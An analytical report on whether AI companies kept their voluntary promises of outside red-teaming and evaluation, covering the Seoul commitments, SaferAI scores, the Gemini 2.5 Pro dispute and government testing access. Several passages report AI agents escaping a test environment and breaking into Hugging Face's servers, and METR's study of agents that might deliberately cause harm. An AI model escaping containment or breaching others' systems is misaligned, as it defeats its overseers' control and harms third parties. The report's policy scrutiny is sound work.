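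Those answers make it more likely that red-teaming was happening at the six companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, than their scores alone would suggest. But they are brief replies to a journalist from companies with an interest in looking good. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with similar claims when they checked them against the commitments. Meta, for example, said it had met its commitment to share safety information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems.

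### Objections to outside testing

Companies and people who have worked with them have given practical reasons for using outsiders sparingly. The best known is Anthropic's complaint about the engineering effort of working with METR. Someone who appears to have worked on METR's side of that project later explained some of the trouble in a reply to Stein-Perlman's post. Anthropic was overhauling the systems it used to run its models, which made it a "big pain" to keep a model available to the evaluators with proper access controls. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. Stein-Perlman answered that this sounded like an unusual source of difficulty. If so, the trouble with that project is weak evidence that later ones would be as hard once the systems had settled down.

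The same person proposed a rule to address companies' reluctance to share unreleased models. Once at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. This would tie outside access to a point when the company has already accepted some risk of leaks, though it wouldn't remove that risk. The rule would not help with a company that trusts its employees more than it trusts METR, and a company can discipline its own employees more easily than METR's staff.

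Another reply to the post reported a blunter objection from an unnamed person at one of the companies, who said that outside evaluators are "very slow" and that the company is far better at drawing out what its own models can do. This is second-hand and anonymous, but it is plausible, because a company's staff know the model, have unrestricted access to it and don't have to wait for permission. However, outsiders may be slow partly because companies give them limited access, which a company could fix.

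Even if the objection is right, it applies to only one of the two reasons AI Lab Watch gives for using external evaluators. They can improve a company's own assessment of risk, and they can provide public accountability if they are free to publish what they find. A company with excellent in-house testers may not improve its risk assessment much by bringing in outsiders, but tests that it runs and reports on itself don't provide public accountability, however good they are.

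These objections do little to excuse a company that skipped the external red-teaming it promised. An evaluator's automated tests can require a reliable connection, high capacity and weeks of support, but a biologist who probes a chatbot for ten hours needs little more than a login and a confidentiality agreement. The risk of leaks remains, but the companies knew about it when they signed.

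## Did companies honour the Seoul commitments on outside evaluation?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let outside specialists evaluate their models since signing the Seoul commitments, although they had committed only to consider such evaluations. Signatories did worse on their main firm commitment, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted only twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one by the end of that year.

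### Who published a safety framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for on-device AI. The remaining six had no framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. 01.ai and MiniMax joined only three days before the deadline, which may excuse them for missing it, but they still had no framework ten months later.

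Sources disagree on whether Zhipu published a framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the company, which it lists under the newer name Z.ai, published one and began to implement it. METR and the non-profit SaferAI both report that it published none. The institute relied partly on companies' survey answers, so it may have credited Zhipu with a document that the other two had not seen or did not count.

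xAI had only a draft ready for the summit. It set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI (2025) dated the finished document 20 August, six months after the summit. In July, with no final framework in place, the company had released a new model, Grok 4. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking ability, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from SaferAI. xAI left these thresholds out of the final version.

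Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Anthropic received the highest, a B-, and six companies received an F. METR's list has no qualifying framework for six of the sixteen, so the F grades probably went to them. The Midas Project found that ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. These included Meta, which had published a framework, so the group was clearly judging what the frameworks said as well as whether they existed. In its announcement, the group criticised vague risk thresholds but did not mention outside evaluation, so a company's grade is poor evidence of how it treated outside testers.

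### What companies promised in their frameworks

SaferAI rates how good a company's risk management would be if the company followed its own framework, not whether it complied with the Seoul commitments. A company could comply fully and still score badly, because Stelling and colleagues took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them.

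The researchers scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, so most could do much better without inventing anything. One of the criteria covers external audit and other outside review:

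| Company | Overall score | Outside audit and review | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with its framework |
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews of whether it follows its procedures |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% | Outside security testing and red-teaming |
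| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | No concrete audit; a remark on the value of external review |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | Possible use of outside expertise |

G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI, which awarded it, also helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 did make an unusually firm promise of annual audits.

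Scores were lower on the criteria closest to external model evaluation. Anthropic earned 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat their evaluations, and both kept discretion over whether to do so. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders check its evaluation methods. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised that outside evaluators could report independently and without suppression. The Seoul text does not ask for this promise, so scoring zero was not a breach. A company could therefore comply with both the Seoul text and its own framework while preventing an evaluator from publishing unfavourable findings.

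The method's main weakness as evidence of what companies did is that the researchers read only the frameworks. Google DeepMind scored 10% for outside review even though it had given outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company can also score well and then not do what it promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that companies ought to write good practices down in public. That is a fair standard for a document meant to hold a company to account, but it is less useful for establishing whether anyone tested a particular model.

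The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, don't help measure change because they were based on research papers and reports on individual models as well as frameworks.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The most detailed public accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google published no safety results at the time. Within days it gave all free users access to the model, while describing the release as "experimental".

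On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was still experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. Fortune (2025) then asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not address the question in its statement. Google had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

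Google published a model card, its usual document for safety results, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TIME described it as eight pages long with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added 17 pages of detailed results and mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not identify them.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each model's outside testers and give the testing dates.

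Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it confirmed that UK AISI had received the model only after 25 March.

PauseAI's supporting document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of "explicitly" breaking paragraph VIII and makes the much weaker allegation that it broke the "spirit" of paragraph I.

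Paragraph I commits companies to assessing risks before deployment. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and nobody has shown otherwise. UK AISI's late access doesn't prove a breach, because the paragraph doesn't give any particular institute a right to test. Google hasn't said publicly when the three private testers had the model, so they may have had it before release. If they didn't, Google released what was arguably the most capable model in the world with no outside evaluation to consider, and it would have to argue that none had been appropriate. That would be hard to argue for such a capable model, though the wording leaves the judgement to Google.

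Calling a model "experimental" is a poor defence under this paragraph, because a model that hundreds of millions of people can use poses the same risks whether or not its maker considers it finished. However, the Seoul text doesn't define deployment, so the parliamentarians asked Google to adopt a definition.

Paragraph VII's transparency duty has no deadline. Google published its report three weeks after the release, which was bad practice, and the first version was thin, but neither clearly violates the paragraph. Critics had a stronger case when they cited the White House commitments, in which Google had promised a report for each significant new release, though that promise did not expressly require the report to appear on release day.

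The case against Google is strongest under paragraph VIII, which commits companies to explain what part outsiders play in risk assessment. For five months Google did not say whether a government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked. Paragraph VII's exemptions do not cover this commitment, and the name of a government institute would hardly qualify for them anyway.

Google's best defence is that paragraph VIII refers to "models and systems" in general, so one standing description of how it uses outside testers would be enough. The text permits that reading, but the more natural one is that the public should be able to learn who assessed a model as important as this. By that standard, Google fell short from March until its statement in August. The wording is too loose to say that Google "explicitly violated" the commitment, but the company probably did not do what the governments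 intended.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days late. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". At the time of the letter, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

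### Outside testing since August 2024

In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, Stein-Perlman could find almost no outside evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models before release. In August, both companies signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the US institute and UK AISI had published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

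An agreement of this kind shows that a government can test a company's models, but not that it tests each one or has enough time and access to test them well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving UK AISI access, almost a year after signing the Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and UK AISI could not verify its final safeguards. Ee and O'Brien had warned that outsiders might not see the version that people use. An evaluator who has tested only earlier safeguards can point out weaknesses but cannot confirm that the company fixed them.

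The deepest access on public record came in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally. METR was studying whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. This can help a tester tell whether an error was deliberate, which is difficult from the answer alone. The companies also let METR review unpublished evidence about how they kept agents under control.

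METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide what unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR could therefore publish conclusions the companies disliked, though a company could withhold some of the evidence readers would need to check them. A few months earlier, all four companies had scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside findings. Their practice in this case was better than their written policies, but without such a promise they could still refuse next time.

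These arrangements also depend on employees who can talk to the evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

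OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he was told that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. In their letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

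Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak as they had before, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers shared or which rules they allegedly broke, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company may reasonably restrict what its staff pass on, even to an evaluator it has hired. But an evaluator often learns where to look from the people who built and tested a system. If employees come to believe they could be fired for speaking frankly with METR, METR may learn less from the same formal access, even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

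### Did the commitments cause the testing?

The Seoul commitments probably caused several companies to write safety frameworks. The first framework dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit, but by March 2025 there were twelve, counting xAI's draft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI released its draft at the later summit that served as the deadline. Cohere, Naver and G42 all published documents of this unusual type within about a year of each other, which is hard to explain without a common prompt.

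The Seoul commitments' effect on testing is much less clear. The August 2024 agreements came three months after Seoul, and the Seoul text, which mentions home governments as possible evaluators, may have made such agreements easier to sign. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already let METR test their models in early 2023. The bigger change between then and late 2024 was that Britain and the United States set up institutes with staff who could do the testing.

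Laws explain some of the later changes to the frameworks. xAI (2025) states that the 30 December 2025 version of its framework complies with California's SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked "genuinely independent audits". SB 53 requires only disclosure, so it cannot directly account for the growth in outside testing, though few companies would want to report that they had used no outside evaluators.

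Companies also have their own reasons to invite outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI needed an account of what had happened that people outside the company would believe, and the Seoul text did not require it to call METR.

Companies seem to be taking their voluntary promises less seriously in general, which suggests that those promises are not driving the growth in testing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments on pausing, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same four companies gave METR its unusually deep access in 2026.

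Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute faced less outside pressure than other signatories. They made the same promises at Seoul but have published neither a framework nor a comparable record of outside evaluation. Some may have no model powerful enough to be in scope, and some may have used outside testers without saying so. Still, the public evidence of serious testing comes mostly from companies that work with CAISI, UK AISI or METR, which suggests that having a capable evaluator available mattered more than signing the commitments.
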